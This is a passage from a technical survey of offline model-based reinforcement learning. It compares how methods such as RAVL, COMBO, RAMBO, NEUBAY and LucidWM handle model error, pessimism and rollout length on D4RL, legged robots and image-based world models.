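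The results of Ni and colleagues support the same explanation. NEUBAY, their method without a penalty, normally uses long rollouts and ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold. When they lowered the threshold so that a tenth of the recorded state-action pairs exceeded it, rollouts became shorter and the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. In the runs that collapsed, estimated values were far above actual performance. They kept the other settings that had worked best with long rollouts, so some of the drop may come from not retuning them.

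This objection does not apply to all evidence of model exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's policies made fireballs vanish in a learned video game. They trained on whole simulated episodes without a value function, so their high scores came from the model itself.

### RAVL: pessimism about values

Sims and colleagues propose a remedy called Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL. It keeps the short rollouts but drops the penalty for model error. Instead, it trains N value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

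Q_n(s,a) ← r + γ min( Q₁(s′,a′), …, Q_N(s′,a′) )

Where training updates the values, all N functions learn from the same targets and roughly agree, so taking the minimum lowers the estimate only slightly. At edge-of-reach states, training doesn't make them agree, and the minimum can be much lower than the average. With ten independent, normally distributed estimates, it is about 1.5 standard deviations lower. If the ten estimates for D in the chain average 50 with a standard deviation of 40, the minimum is about −12 and the policy stays in A. With a standard deviation of 10, the minimum is about 35 and the policy still leaves. RAVL, like an ensemble of dynamics models, is therefore vulnerable to all its members being wrong together. It reduces this risk by using a training term from EDAC that makes the value functions differ more.

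In the artificial environment, RAVL did about as well as the run with corrected values, and its value functions disagreed most at edge-of-reach states. On the nine D4RL datasets in the experiment above, RAVL averaged 93.8 with the learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. In the test with the true dynamics, it had one advantage over the loop without a penalty, because Sims and colleagues tried four weights for its EDAC term on each dataset and the loop had no comparable setting to adjust.

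RAVL with learned models averages 77.3 across all twelve datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. So a method can come close to the best penalty-based scores of its time without estimating model error. EDAC, which takes a minimum over value functions but has no dynamics model, averages 76.0, so the learned model adds little on average. It adds more on half-cheetah, where RAVL scores 78.7 on the medium data and 74.9 on the mixed data, compared with 65.9 and 61.3 for EDAC.

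Sims and colleagues attribute this to what each method penalises. EDAC updates values only for recorded actions, so its value functions give conflicting estimates for any action unlike those in the data, and its policy avoids all such actions. RAVL also updates values for the policy's own actions in the model. Its estimates conflict mainly for states at the edge, so the policy is freer to depart from the recorded behaviour.

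### Why penalties for model error helped

A penalty for model error can keep a policy away from edge-of-reach states even if the model is right. In the chain, the policy leaves A because moving right seems to be worth 36.5. Subtracting 33 from the reward for the step from C to D lowers this value to just under 10, so the policy stays at A. The penalty would have this effect whatever the reason for applying it, even if that reason were a mistaken estimate of model error.

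On real tasks, this works if uncertainty about the dynamics is high where values are untrained. Both the uncertainty and the share of untrained values should increase with distance from the data. Sims and colleagues found that the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value functions was 0.49 on hopper mixed, 0.43 on walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on half-cheetah medium. These figures support the explanation only weakly, since even at 0.49 a linear relationship accounts for about a quarter of the variation in either quantity. The correlations also don't show how much of the benefit came from avoiding untrained values and how much from avoiding bad predictions.

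The experiment with the true dynamics shows that a better score with a penalty is not, by itself, evidence of model exploitation. The score would improve in the same way if the model were accurate and the penalty only kept values from exploding. The experiment also means that a method relying on the penalty for this purpose can get worse with a better model, because the penalty shrinks while the rollouts stay short.

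### Where model error still matters

Sims and colleagues limit their claim to benchmarks like D4RL's running robots, where learned models are highly accurate. They describe model error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty in other environments. When they tested RAVL on tasks where the learner sees only images, they kept a penalty for disagreement between dynamics models because RAVL did better with it.

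Model error is also the reason rollouts are short. With a perfect simulator, researchers could run full-length rollouts instead of stopping after five steps, and training would update the states that are now at the edge. An inaccurate model therefore does harm directly, when a policy exploits its errors, and indirectly, when researchers shorten the rollouts to limit those errors and rely more on the value function to estimate returns. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) treats this trade-off as the main obstacle to using models for long tasks, and tries to ease it with models that predict the result of several actions at once.

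Wrong predictions can also lead a learner to use untrained values. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies online learners whose models sometimes predict states that the real environment never or rarely produces. The values of such states are arbitrary, and using them as targets misleads the policy. The proposed remedy is to run the model backwards from a recorded state, so that every target uses the value of a state that occurred. This method coped with an imperfect model better than other variants in an environment designed to show the problem and on three standard tasks. A better model would have helped in these cases, whereas it makes no difference to D in the chain.

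Results on tasks other than the running robots are hard to attribute to either cause. Jackson and colleagues tested ten offline methods on nine datasets. On the datasets without running robots, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and never beat behavioural cloning, however much tuning was allowed. Models of mazes and robot hands may be less accurate, but they partly blame settings that suit only the running robots. They also kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, an algorithm that has no dynamics model of its own and keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This combination beat MOPO, MOReL and COMBO on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the rest. So the dynamics model was not the only thing limiting MOPO, although staying close to the data also gives a policy fewer chances to exploit the model.

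### What remains of the lower-bound theorem

This is consistent with the theorem behind MOPO. With the true dynamics, an error estimate of u = 0 is admissible everywhere, the penalised return equals the true return, and the policy with the highest penalised return is the best policy. But the theorem assumes that training finds that policy, and in the experiment it doesn't. Because the model is perfect, all of the loss on hopper and walker2d comes from this failure. The theorem doesn't bound that loss, and a more accurate model or a better error estimate doesn't necessarily reduce it.

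The value function's estimate can also differ from the penalised return. In the chain, it is 36.5 for a policy whose penalised and true returns are both 0. The theorem doesn't cover the value function's estimates, so it doesn't guarantee that an estimate from short rollouts is a lower bound.

Short rollouts can still give a valid bound if the learner adds up the penalised rewards for k steps and then assumes the worst possible return, instead of using the value function's estimate. MOReL's HALT state does something similar in unknown regions. But this bound is weak when k is small. If rewards can't be negative and γ is 0.99, a robot that gets a reward of 1 at every step has a true return of 100, while a five-step rollout guarantees only 4.9. A 500-step rollout would guarantee 99.3 with a perfect model, but with a learned one the penalties would have to cover 500 steps of model error.

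## Can exploitation be prevented without penalising estimated model error?

A learner can guard against a wrong model without estimating how wrong it is at each state and action. COMBO lowers its value estimates where simulated experience differs from the dataset. RAMBO retrains the dynamics model to predict bad outcomes where data are missing. Bayesian methods train one policy in many plausible models and maximise its average return rather than a lower bound.

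### COMBO: lowering values outside the dataset

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, keep MOPO's training loop but drop its penalty. Instead, they add a term to the loss that trains the value function:

β × (average Q in model rollouts − average Q in the dataset)

Minimising this term lowers the values of states and actions that the policy visits in the model and raises the values of recorded ones. The term extends conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses no dynamics model and lowers the values of untried actions in recorded states.

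If the values are stored in a table, one can solve for the result. Let p_model be a state-action pair's share of the rollouts, p_data its share of the dataset, and p_mix its share of the mixture on which the value function trains. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s,a) = usual target − β (p_model − p_data) / p_mix

Suppose a fraction f of the mixture is real data and the policy itself generates the rollouts. For a pair that never occurs in the dataset, p_data is 0 and p_mix is (1−f) × p_model, so the penalty is β/(1−f). This penalty is the same for every such pair, however accurate the model's prediction is.

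In the two-action example, f = ½ gives the unseen action a penalty of 2β. Ignoring corrections in later states, this lowers its value from 8.1 to 8.1 − 2β. The known action needs no correction once the policy takes it as often as it appears in the data, so its value is 5.4. The learner prefers the known action if β is above 1.35, but the unseen action's value is a lower bound only if β is at least 2.7. The penalty would be just as large if the model were right about the unseen action.

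Yu and colleagues prove that a large enough β makes the average value at the starting states a lower bound on the true return, though the values of individual recorded states may still be too high. A small β is enough if there is plenty of data or the model's errors are small, so checking whether β is large enough still requires some knowledge of those errors. COMBO replaces an error estimate for every state and action with a single β for the whole task, which is simpler but less precise.

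COMBO did best on tasks that differ from the recorded ones. On the half-cheetah jumping task it scored 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to close a door, but the recordings showed it opening the door. COMBO succeeded in 98.3 per cent of attempts, MOPO in 65.8 per cent and MOReL in 42.9 per cent. On the ant task with a 30-degree turn, COMBO's lead over MOReL was only about 4 per cent.

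Yu and colleagues suggest that penalties failed on such tasks because the policy has to go far from the data, where uncertainty estimates are poor. On the jumping and ant tasks, a linear fit to MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the true error badly. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether a better estimate would have closed the gap.

They also chose COMBO's settings without using the simulator. They compared a small set of candidates and took the one with the lowest value of the added term, a sign that values in the model were not inflated. COMBO averaged 66.8 on D4RL's running robots, far above MOPO's original 36.7 but below the 70.3 that MOPO reaches in more recent comparisons.

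### RAMBO: a model trained against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn the worst-case theory of Uehara and Sun into an algorithm. The policy and the model play a game in which the policy tries to raise its return and the model tries to lower it while still fitting the data. The model minimises

w × (the policy's return in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

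where w sets the strength of the adversarial part. After ordinary model fitting, RAMBO repeats three steps.

1. Simulate short rollouts and use them to improve the value function and the policy.
2. Simulate the policy again, and compare the value of each predicted outcome, r + γV(s′), with the expected value Q(s,a).
3. Change the model so that outcomes better than expected become less likely and worse ones more likely, while also fitting a batch of real data.

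In the two-action example, the model initially gives the unseen action a 0.9 probability of reaching Good. The data contain no examples of this action to constrain that probability, so the adversarial part lowers it step by step. Once it falls below 0.6, the known action has the higher return and the policy switches to it.

Data protect the known action from the same treatment, but only if w is small. With w = 0.0003, minimising the loss as written lowers its probability of reaching Good from 0.6 to about 0.599. With w = 0.1 the probability falls to about 0.39, and the predicted return drops from the correct 5.4 to 3.5. (RAMBO also normalises the adversarial part, so its own weights aren't on quite this scale.)

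RAMBO doesn't compute the worst-case return that Uehara and Sun's lower bound requires. It replaces the limit on total variation distance with the likelihood term, sets w by hand, and takes a limited number of training steps. The guarantee therefore applies to the problem that inspired RAMBO, but not to RAMBO's output.

On D4RL's running robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 57.9 for the same method without adversarial training. Part of this difference comes from selection. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings on each dataset, one of them without adversarial training (w = 0), and reported the best, which on some datasets was w = 0. When they chose among the three with a rule that needs no simulator, the average was 65.5, still slightly above the 64.4 for MOReL and 64.1 for COMBO in their comparison.

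In a small test with a one-dimensional action, COMBO's corrections created local peaks in the value function where the policy could get stuck during training. RAMBO's policy got stuck less often because RAMBO starts with an ordinary model and becomes pessimistic gradually. Over 20 runs, the average score was 1.49 for RAMBO and 1.41 for COMBO.

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that RAMBO's adversarial weight is hard to tune. When they reran RAMBO on the medium-expert half-cheetah data, value estimates were about the same with weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005, but fell without limit with 0.05 or 0.1. With 0.1, the gradients also exploded. If the usual weight of 0.0003 hardly affects the values, it isn't clear how adversarial training produced the higher scores.

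Their replacement, ROMI, sets the degree of pessimism with a distance ξ. For each recorded next state, it samples states within ξ of that state and finds the lowest value among them. The model then learns to predict a next state with roughly that value. Qiao and colleagues report that ROMI clearly beats RAMBO, with the largest gains on datasets where RAMBO is weak.

The proof behind ROMI equates this lowest value with the worst case over all models within an average Wasserstein distance of ξ. The two are equal only if no outcome may move further than ξ. Suppose the robot's predicted landing spot is 2 centimetres from a drop and ξ is 1 centimetre. Every spot within 1 centimetre of the prediction is safe. But a model that puts half the probability on the predicted spot and half just over the edge is within an average distance of 1 centimetre, and its expected value can be much lower. ROMI is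 therefore less pessimistic than its theory implies.

### Averaging over plausible models

The Bayesian route starts from a probability distribution over models, the *posterior*, which describes how plausible each model is given the data. The learner maximises

average of η_m(π) over models m drawn from the posterior

A worst-case learner would use the minimum over the models instead of the average. The average is never lower than that minimum and can be higher than the true return, so it isn't a lower bound.

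Under this objective, a policy can benefit from memory. The true dynamics are unknown but stay the same throughout an episode, so early steps are evidence about later ones. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The recorded data cover only lever A, which gives a reward half the time. An ensemble trained on them disagrees about ten times as much about lever B as about lever A. If the penalty on disagreement is large enough, the learner always pulls A, however often B would give a reward. Without a penalty, the policy learns to try B for a while when deployed and then stay with the better lever.

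An episode has 100 pulls. Suppose the policy tries B ten times first. If B gives a reward 90 per cent of the time, the policy earns about 90 instead of 50. If B gives a reward 10 per cent of the time, the policy earns about 46, a loss of 4. The possible gain is ten times the possible loss because the policy can switch back after a bad start.

The result depends on the posterior. An ensemble only approximates a posterior, and its predictions about B come from random starting weights and the way the networks extrapolate. If every member wrongly predicted that B rarely gives a reward, training would not lead the policy to try it.

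### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' full method, applies this idea to robots. It trains 100 models, where earlier methods train five or seven. It picks one model for each rollout and keeps it to the end. MOPO and similar methods pick a new model at every step, which would prevent a policy from using the first part of a rollout to work out how the rest will behave.

A rollout can start at any recorded state, and the policy also receives the real history that led there. The rollout ends only when the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its largest value in the dataset. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

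Long rollouts rely less on value estimates for edge-of-reach states, but they let prediction errors build up over more steps. NEUBAY therefore uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on half-cheetah, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps.

NEUBAY averages 80.1 on the twelve D4RL running-robot datasets, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the best pessimistic method in the comparison. It is further behind on other benchmarks. On NeoRL, which has the same robots but narrower data, it scores 64.7 against VIPO's 73.3. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only at the goal, it scores 28.8, while the best method with a dynamics model, LEQ, scores 64.9.

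Ni and colleagues also changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The Adroit column below covers three robot-hand tasks and the AntMaze column covers four mazes, leaving out tasks on which the method scores zero.

| Version | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
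| cut at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| cut at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| small penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| large penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| no memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Rollout length matters most on the running robots. Memory matters much less there. Removing it lowers the score by about 4 points on D4RL and raises it by 2 on NeoRL, so most of NEUBAY's success on these robots can't come from adapting during the episode, as the bandit example illustrated. But in the mazes, the version without memory fails almost completely.

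The bandit example suggests that NEUBAY should do best when the recorded behaviour is poor, and the results partly support this. NEUBAY is among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low quality or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. It does badly on the medium hopper data, which came from a single partly trained policy, and adding a penalty there nearly doubled its score.

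An average over datasets hides such cases. Adding the best penalty only on the medium and random hopper datasets would raise NEUBAY's D4RL average to about 86.4, above VIPO's. However, the two datasets need different penalties, which the researchers found by testing in the simulator. They also tuned the other settings without a penalty, so a penalised version might score higher than the table shows.

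The AntMaze results show that one kind of pessimism failed in the mazes, not that all pessimism is harmful there. A penalty on disagreement ruined NEUBAY's scores, but LEQ is also pessimistic, because it fits its value function to the lower part of the range of predicted outcomes.

### Is cutting a rollout pessimism under another name?

NEUBAY has no penalty, but it still uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to stop relying on the model. MOReL does too, but it then sends the policy to the HALT state. NEUBAY instead uses a value estimate for the last predicted state, as if the episode had continued.

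Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and its rollout leaves the trusted region after 50 steps. The discounted rewards up to that point sum to 39.5.

| Treatment of the last state | Predicted return |
|---|---|
| HALT with a reward of −1 per step | −21 |
| HALT with a reward of 0 | 39.5 |
| value estimate of 100 | 100 |
| value estimate of 200 | 160.5 |

If the robot really falls at that point and earns nothing more, the true return is 39.5. Both versions of HALT give a valid lower bound, but the value estimates of 100 and 200 do not. Cutting the rollout stops the policy from collecting imaginary rewards beyond the threshold, but the value function can still predict them.

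The experiments confirm that penalising model error and cutting rollouts short have different effects. Stronger pessimism should lower value estimates, but cutting NEUBAY's rollouts earlier made the estimates far too high. A penalty and a cut can also work together. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, another 2026 method, which uses a penalty and simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong.

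NEUBAY still includes some caution. The policy gets no simulated experience beyond the threshold, so it is unlikely to discover good behaviour there. Training often uses a large share of real data, which Ni and colleagues call a softened regulariser. Their definition of conservatism also excludes standard online-learning measures against overestimation. Their results show that a learner can do without a deliberate penalty on these tasks, but not that it can rely on the model everywhere.

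### Mixing optimism and pessimism

Optimism works well in online learning, because the learner tries the actions it overrates and sees that they do worse than it predicted. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive offline, where the learner can't test its estimates this way. Some recent methods therefore use optimism only in stages where the resulting mistakes can still be corrected.

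*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ORPO, which trains two policies. The first explores the model and receives a bonus for uncertainty, r + λu. ORPO then relabels the first policy's rollouts with the penalised reward, r − λu, and uses them to train the second policy, which is deployed. The deployed policy therefore still has a pessimistic objective, and the optimistic policy only supplies it with more varied experience.

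This can help because the policy that maximises a penalised reward may be hard to find. In a two-dimensional test, the data covered a diagonal strip and the high rewards lay in one corner, beyond a region of rising uncertainty. MOPO's policy never reached the corner, while ORPO's did, although both were trained to maximise the same penalised reward. Zhai and colleagues report that ORPO outperformed penalised baselines by 30 per cent on D4RL, but the gains were uneven. ORPO scored 73.4 on the medium half-cheetah data but only 30.4 on medium hopper, where COMBO scored 94.9.

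Lin and colleagues' PhyB produces a value between the average and the worst case of its models' predictions. It weights each of the k most pessimistic models in proportion to exp(−q/τ), where q is the model's predicted value and a larger τ makes the weights more even. If ten models predict values of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the worst case is 10 and the average is 55. With k = 5, PhyB's value is about 15.5 if τ is 10, and close to 30 if τ is very large. Lin and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic variant of Thompson sampling, an exploration method that draws a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true.

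Another approach is to choose the degree of pessimism after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that train offline and then keep learning in the real environment. In its first experiment, the most pessimistic of four policies did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four other settings. Its method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies with different balances between predicted reward and certainty. After deployment, it chooses one of them at every step based on the current state, and uses the rewards it receives to update how it chooses.

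### What a failure costs

HiP3 and NEUBAY both rely on experience after deployment, which helps only if the early mistakes are tolerable. A bad pull in the bandit loses at most one unit of reward, whereas a patient who reacts badly to an untried treatment may not survive to try another.

Suppose nine out of ten equally plausible models predict that an untried action gains 10, and the tenth predicts that it loses L. A learner that averages the predictions favours the action as long as L is below 90. A worst-case learner rejects it even if L is only 1. If the policy can notice the loss early and switch back, L is small, and the worst-case learner gives up a likely gain to avoid a small loss. If the action could wreck the robot, L may be far above 90, and the averaging learner also rejects it, provided that the reward function includes the full damage and one of the models predicts it.

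Rigter notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that a worst-case approach can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. But he argues that passengers and regulators would be more reassured to know that a self-driving car avoids catastrophe even in unlikely situations than that it usually avoids crashes.

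When a policy is run many times, bad luck from randomness in the environment averages out, but a mistaken belief about the dynamics doesn't, because the same mistake affects every run. For example, a hospital that adopts a policy based on a wrong model exposes all its patients to the same error.

An intermediate aim is to maximise *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. Rigter applies this measure to Bayesian learning, where it covers both bad luck and mistaken beliefs. The user chooses the percentage to show how much risk they accept, whereas the meaning of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the uncertainty estimate.

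D4RL scores are of little help in deciding which aim is right, since they are averages and the only consequence of a simulated fall is lost reward. The variation between training runs is more informative for someone who will deploy a single policy. On the medium walker2d data, NEUBAY's average of 106.4 is well above VIPO's 93.1, but its standard deviation is 23.0, compared with VIPO's 1.8. On the random hopper data, the standard deviations are 28.5 for NEUBAY and 1.9 for VIPO. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the uncertainty penalty back for safety-critical applications.

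## Do the problem and the remedy carry over to robots and image-based world models?

Experiments on a four-legged robot show that policies exploit learned models there too, and that a penalty for uncertainty helps if its weight is right. Many newer models, usually called *world models*, predict camera images or a compressed version of them. Uncertainty estimates are less reliable in these models, and the methods that have improved real robot arms rely on short rollouts, fresh data and filtering instead. Neither these methods nor the uncertainty penalty guarantees a lower bound on the true return.

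### Penalties on a legged robot

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. They trained the policies inside a learned model, using a version of MOPO's penalty. The state has 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and the angle of each joint. A recurrent network reads the last 32 states and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Five small output networks, or *heads*, share this memory, and each predicts the next state. The penalty is λ times the variance of their predictions. Rollouts lasted 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, while MOPO's lasted at most five steps on the standard tasks.

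When the weight λ was 0.5 or lower, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or couldn't walk at all. When λ was 2 or higher, the robot stood still or barely moved. When λ was 1, it walked. As with MOPO, finding the right weight required tests outside the model.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of walking data (180,000 transitions) from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware. They report that the penalty alone was not enough for fully stable training on these data. The reward depends on when the feet and knees touch the ground, which the recordings didn't show. They suggest adding simulated data, but this brings back the physics simulator they wanted to avoid.

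In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) repeated the penalty experiment with their own code and 6 million simulated transitions. Without a penalty, the policy earned the most reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the return in the model and in the simulator, but also lowered the task reward in the model. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot walks better.

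### An audit of the legged robot's model

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined the model that Li and colleagues released. After 100 steps, the disagreement between the model's heads had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its true error, higher than for the ensembles on half-cheetah and hopper. But the disagreement was far too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68 per cent of outcomes would lie within that distance of the prediction, whereas only 4.6 per cent did.

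A single larger λ cannot correct this at every step, because the factor by which the disagreement is too small grows with the number of steps. To cover 68 per cent of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368. A λ that is right for the first step is therefore almost five times too small by the hundredth.

This is partly because the heads share about 89 per cent of their parameters, so they can disagree only about what the shared memory contains. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads after every step, which stops their differences from building up as the errors do. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

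MOPO's original penalty, based on the standard deviation that each network predicts, would have been no use here. The released code trains this number by drawing a random sample from the predicted bell curve and squaring its distance from the recorded outcome s′. For a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the average loss is

(μ − s′)² + σ²

This is smallest at σ = 0, whatever the data, so training drives σ towards zero. At 100 steps, the error was more than 11,000 times the predicted standard deviation.

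Singh also trained new models on the 10,000 steps of walking that Li and colleagues released, and tested the resulting policies in a separate physics simulator. Policies trained in three models without an ensemble, and so without a penalty, had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but all three fell in every test episode. A policy from the released model had a lower predicted return, 2.07, but fell in only 10 per cent of test episodes, though later policies from that model fell more often. The recordings gave the new models no examples of a fall, and at most 0.2 per cent of the episodes simulated in these models ended in one.

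Adding a penalty didn't solve this. Singh retrained the model with five heads on the same data, and of two policies trained in it, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. In another model, trained on 6 million simulated transitions, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode at once. Episodes in the model shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh traces part of this failure to mistakes in the model's training, but the theory predicts this response when the penalty per step exceeds the reward.

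Better predictions didn't reliably produce better policies either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from the test simulator. All 18 then predicted that simulator more accurately one and eight steps ahead, yet policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. A better guide was to take a policy that already walks, run it inside each model, and see whether it still walked. An offline learner could use this check if it has a copy of the behaviour policy. The audit covers only one robot with one gait. Singh ran no hardware tests and trained each policy only briefly, on a laptop.

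### What changes when the model works with images

A colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Dreamer, a widely used family of methods, compresses each image and the history before it into a *latent state*, a much shorter list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. The model predicts future latent states and rewards, and the policy trains on these predictions rather than on images.

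Distance between latent states has no fixed scale. If a network made every latent number ten times larger and its later layers divided by ten, its predicted images and rewards would stay the same, but the disagreement between ensemble members would be ten times larger. A penalty weight or threshold that suits one trained model may therefore be useless for another. The same is true of the constant L in bounds based on Wasserstein distance. Total variation distance avoids this problem, but a bound on it in latent space covers only what the latent state contains. If the compression drops a small object, the model can predict the next latent state perfectly and still get the reward wrong.

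Large ensembles also take a lot of compute. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained its video model on 16 processors for about seven days of general training and 8 processors for about three days on the robot's tasks, a total of about 136 processor-days. An ensemble of 100 such models, the size NEUBAY uses, would take about 37 processor-years. A less compute-intensive option is to train several small networks on the latent states of a single large model and measure how much they disagree.

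### Disagreement can shrink while the error grows

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this option on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. They trained Dreamer's latent model online, along with five small networks that predict the next latent state. They started 50-step rollouts from states where these networks agreed closely and from states where they disagreed strongly. To measure the true error, they decoded the robot's body position from each latent state and compared it with the position in a simulator that executed the same actions.

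The error grew with the length of the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. But the disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, and quickly fell to the same low level after starting high in rollouts from unfamiliar ones.

Berger and colleagues explain this as an *attractor*, meaning that the latent model's predictions tend to move towards states that resemble its training data, even if the real robot would end up elsewhere. Suppose a simulated robot stumbles in a way that is absent from the training data. After a few steps, the model may predict a normal stride, while the real robot would be on the ground. The five networks make similar predictions about what follows a normal stride, so their disagreement is small. Disagreement measures whether the next step is familiar, and can't show that the rollout no longer matches what the real robot would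 do. In an ensemble that predicts the robot's state directly, an unfamiliar start instead led to unstable predictions and high disagreement.

The attractor also affects predicted rewards. When the policy acted on imagined states, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably because the familiar states came largely from successful behaviour. A penalty on disagreement would do little about this, since it would be smallest late in the rollout, where the error is largest. The evidence for the attractor comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, so it is weaker than the evidence for the growing error. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation and suspect that it results from how the model learns its latent states.

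Latent models don't always overestimate reward. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compares a latent driving model with the real environment by giving both the same recorded actions. The model gave too much probability to very negative rewards, and so predicted too many collisions and departures from the road. This is compatible with policies exploiting latent models, because the driving policy couldn't choose its actions in response to the model's mistakes.

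### Measuring evidence instead of disagreement

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, study a different failure, which can occur when a state and an action each appear in the training data but never together. The network may still assign nearly all the probability to one outcome, so a measure of the prediction's spread will indicate high confidence.

DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, describes part of the latent state by choosing among fixed categories, and mixes 1 per cent of uniform probability into every such prediction. Wen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming the same amount of evidence for every transition, whether or not the data contain anything like it. Their own model, LucidWM, lets the amount of evidence S vary and defines *doubt* as

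u = W/(W + S)

where W is a fixed weight for having no evidence. With W = 2, doubt is 0.01 if S is 198, 0.5 if S is 2, and 1 if S is 0. A term in the training loss pushes S towards zero everywhere, while fitting the recorded transitions pushes it back up where there are data.

LucidWM then multiplies the *trust* in each step, (1 − u)/0.99, along the whole rollout. Five steps with a doubt of 0.1 leave a trust of 0.62, and fifteen leave 0.24. Later steps can't raise the product, however familiar they look. This addresses the weakness that Berger and colleagues found, if the model's doubt rises when the rollout first goes wrong. As trust falls, the training target depends less on the rest of the rollout and more on the value function.

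In one test, LucidWM's doubt measure rose above an alarm level before each of 20 falls, while the spread of the predictions gave no warning of any. In a navigation task, a policy that abandoned its course when trust fell sharply reached the goal in 190 steps instead of 362. Wen and colleagues also prove a two-sided bound on the error of the trust-weighted return, assuming the value function is already correct. The bound depends on the model's true error at each step, which a learner doesn't know, so a learner couldn't compute a lower bound from it.

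### Cutting rollouts in latent models

Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network to estimate whether an imagined rollout is heading into sparse parts of the latent space. When the network's signal crosses a threshold, DreamerV3's training target uses the value function's estimate for the current state instead of further predicted rewards. A softer version switches gradually.

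Gupta and Lee write that such a cut shifts reliance to the value function and doesn't remove the error. They prove only that an earlier cut reduces the random variation in the target. They also say their signal lacks the guarantees that pessimistic offline methods assume for detecting unknown transitions. The signal may share the weakness of ensemble disagreement, since a rollout that drifts back to familiar latent states would appear to be in a dense region.

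Zymla and colleagues already use disagreement to cut rollouts short while the dynamics model is learning. A recurrent model trains by predicting many steps ahead from its own outputs, and early in training most of those steps are worthless. Ending these rollouts when the heads disagreed too much made the legged robot's model as accurate as fixed 32-step training did, with 72 per cent fewer steps. They then replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without looking at the disagreement, and the model became equally accurate. So the benefit came from lengthening the rollouts gradually, and the disagreement only set the pace. Cutting rollouts this way made no clear difference to the policies they trained in the model.

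### Robot arms that practise in imagined video

Many robot arms now run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Several groups have tried to improve them by letting them practise in a video model, which generates the images the robot's cameras would show after each movement.

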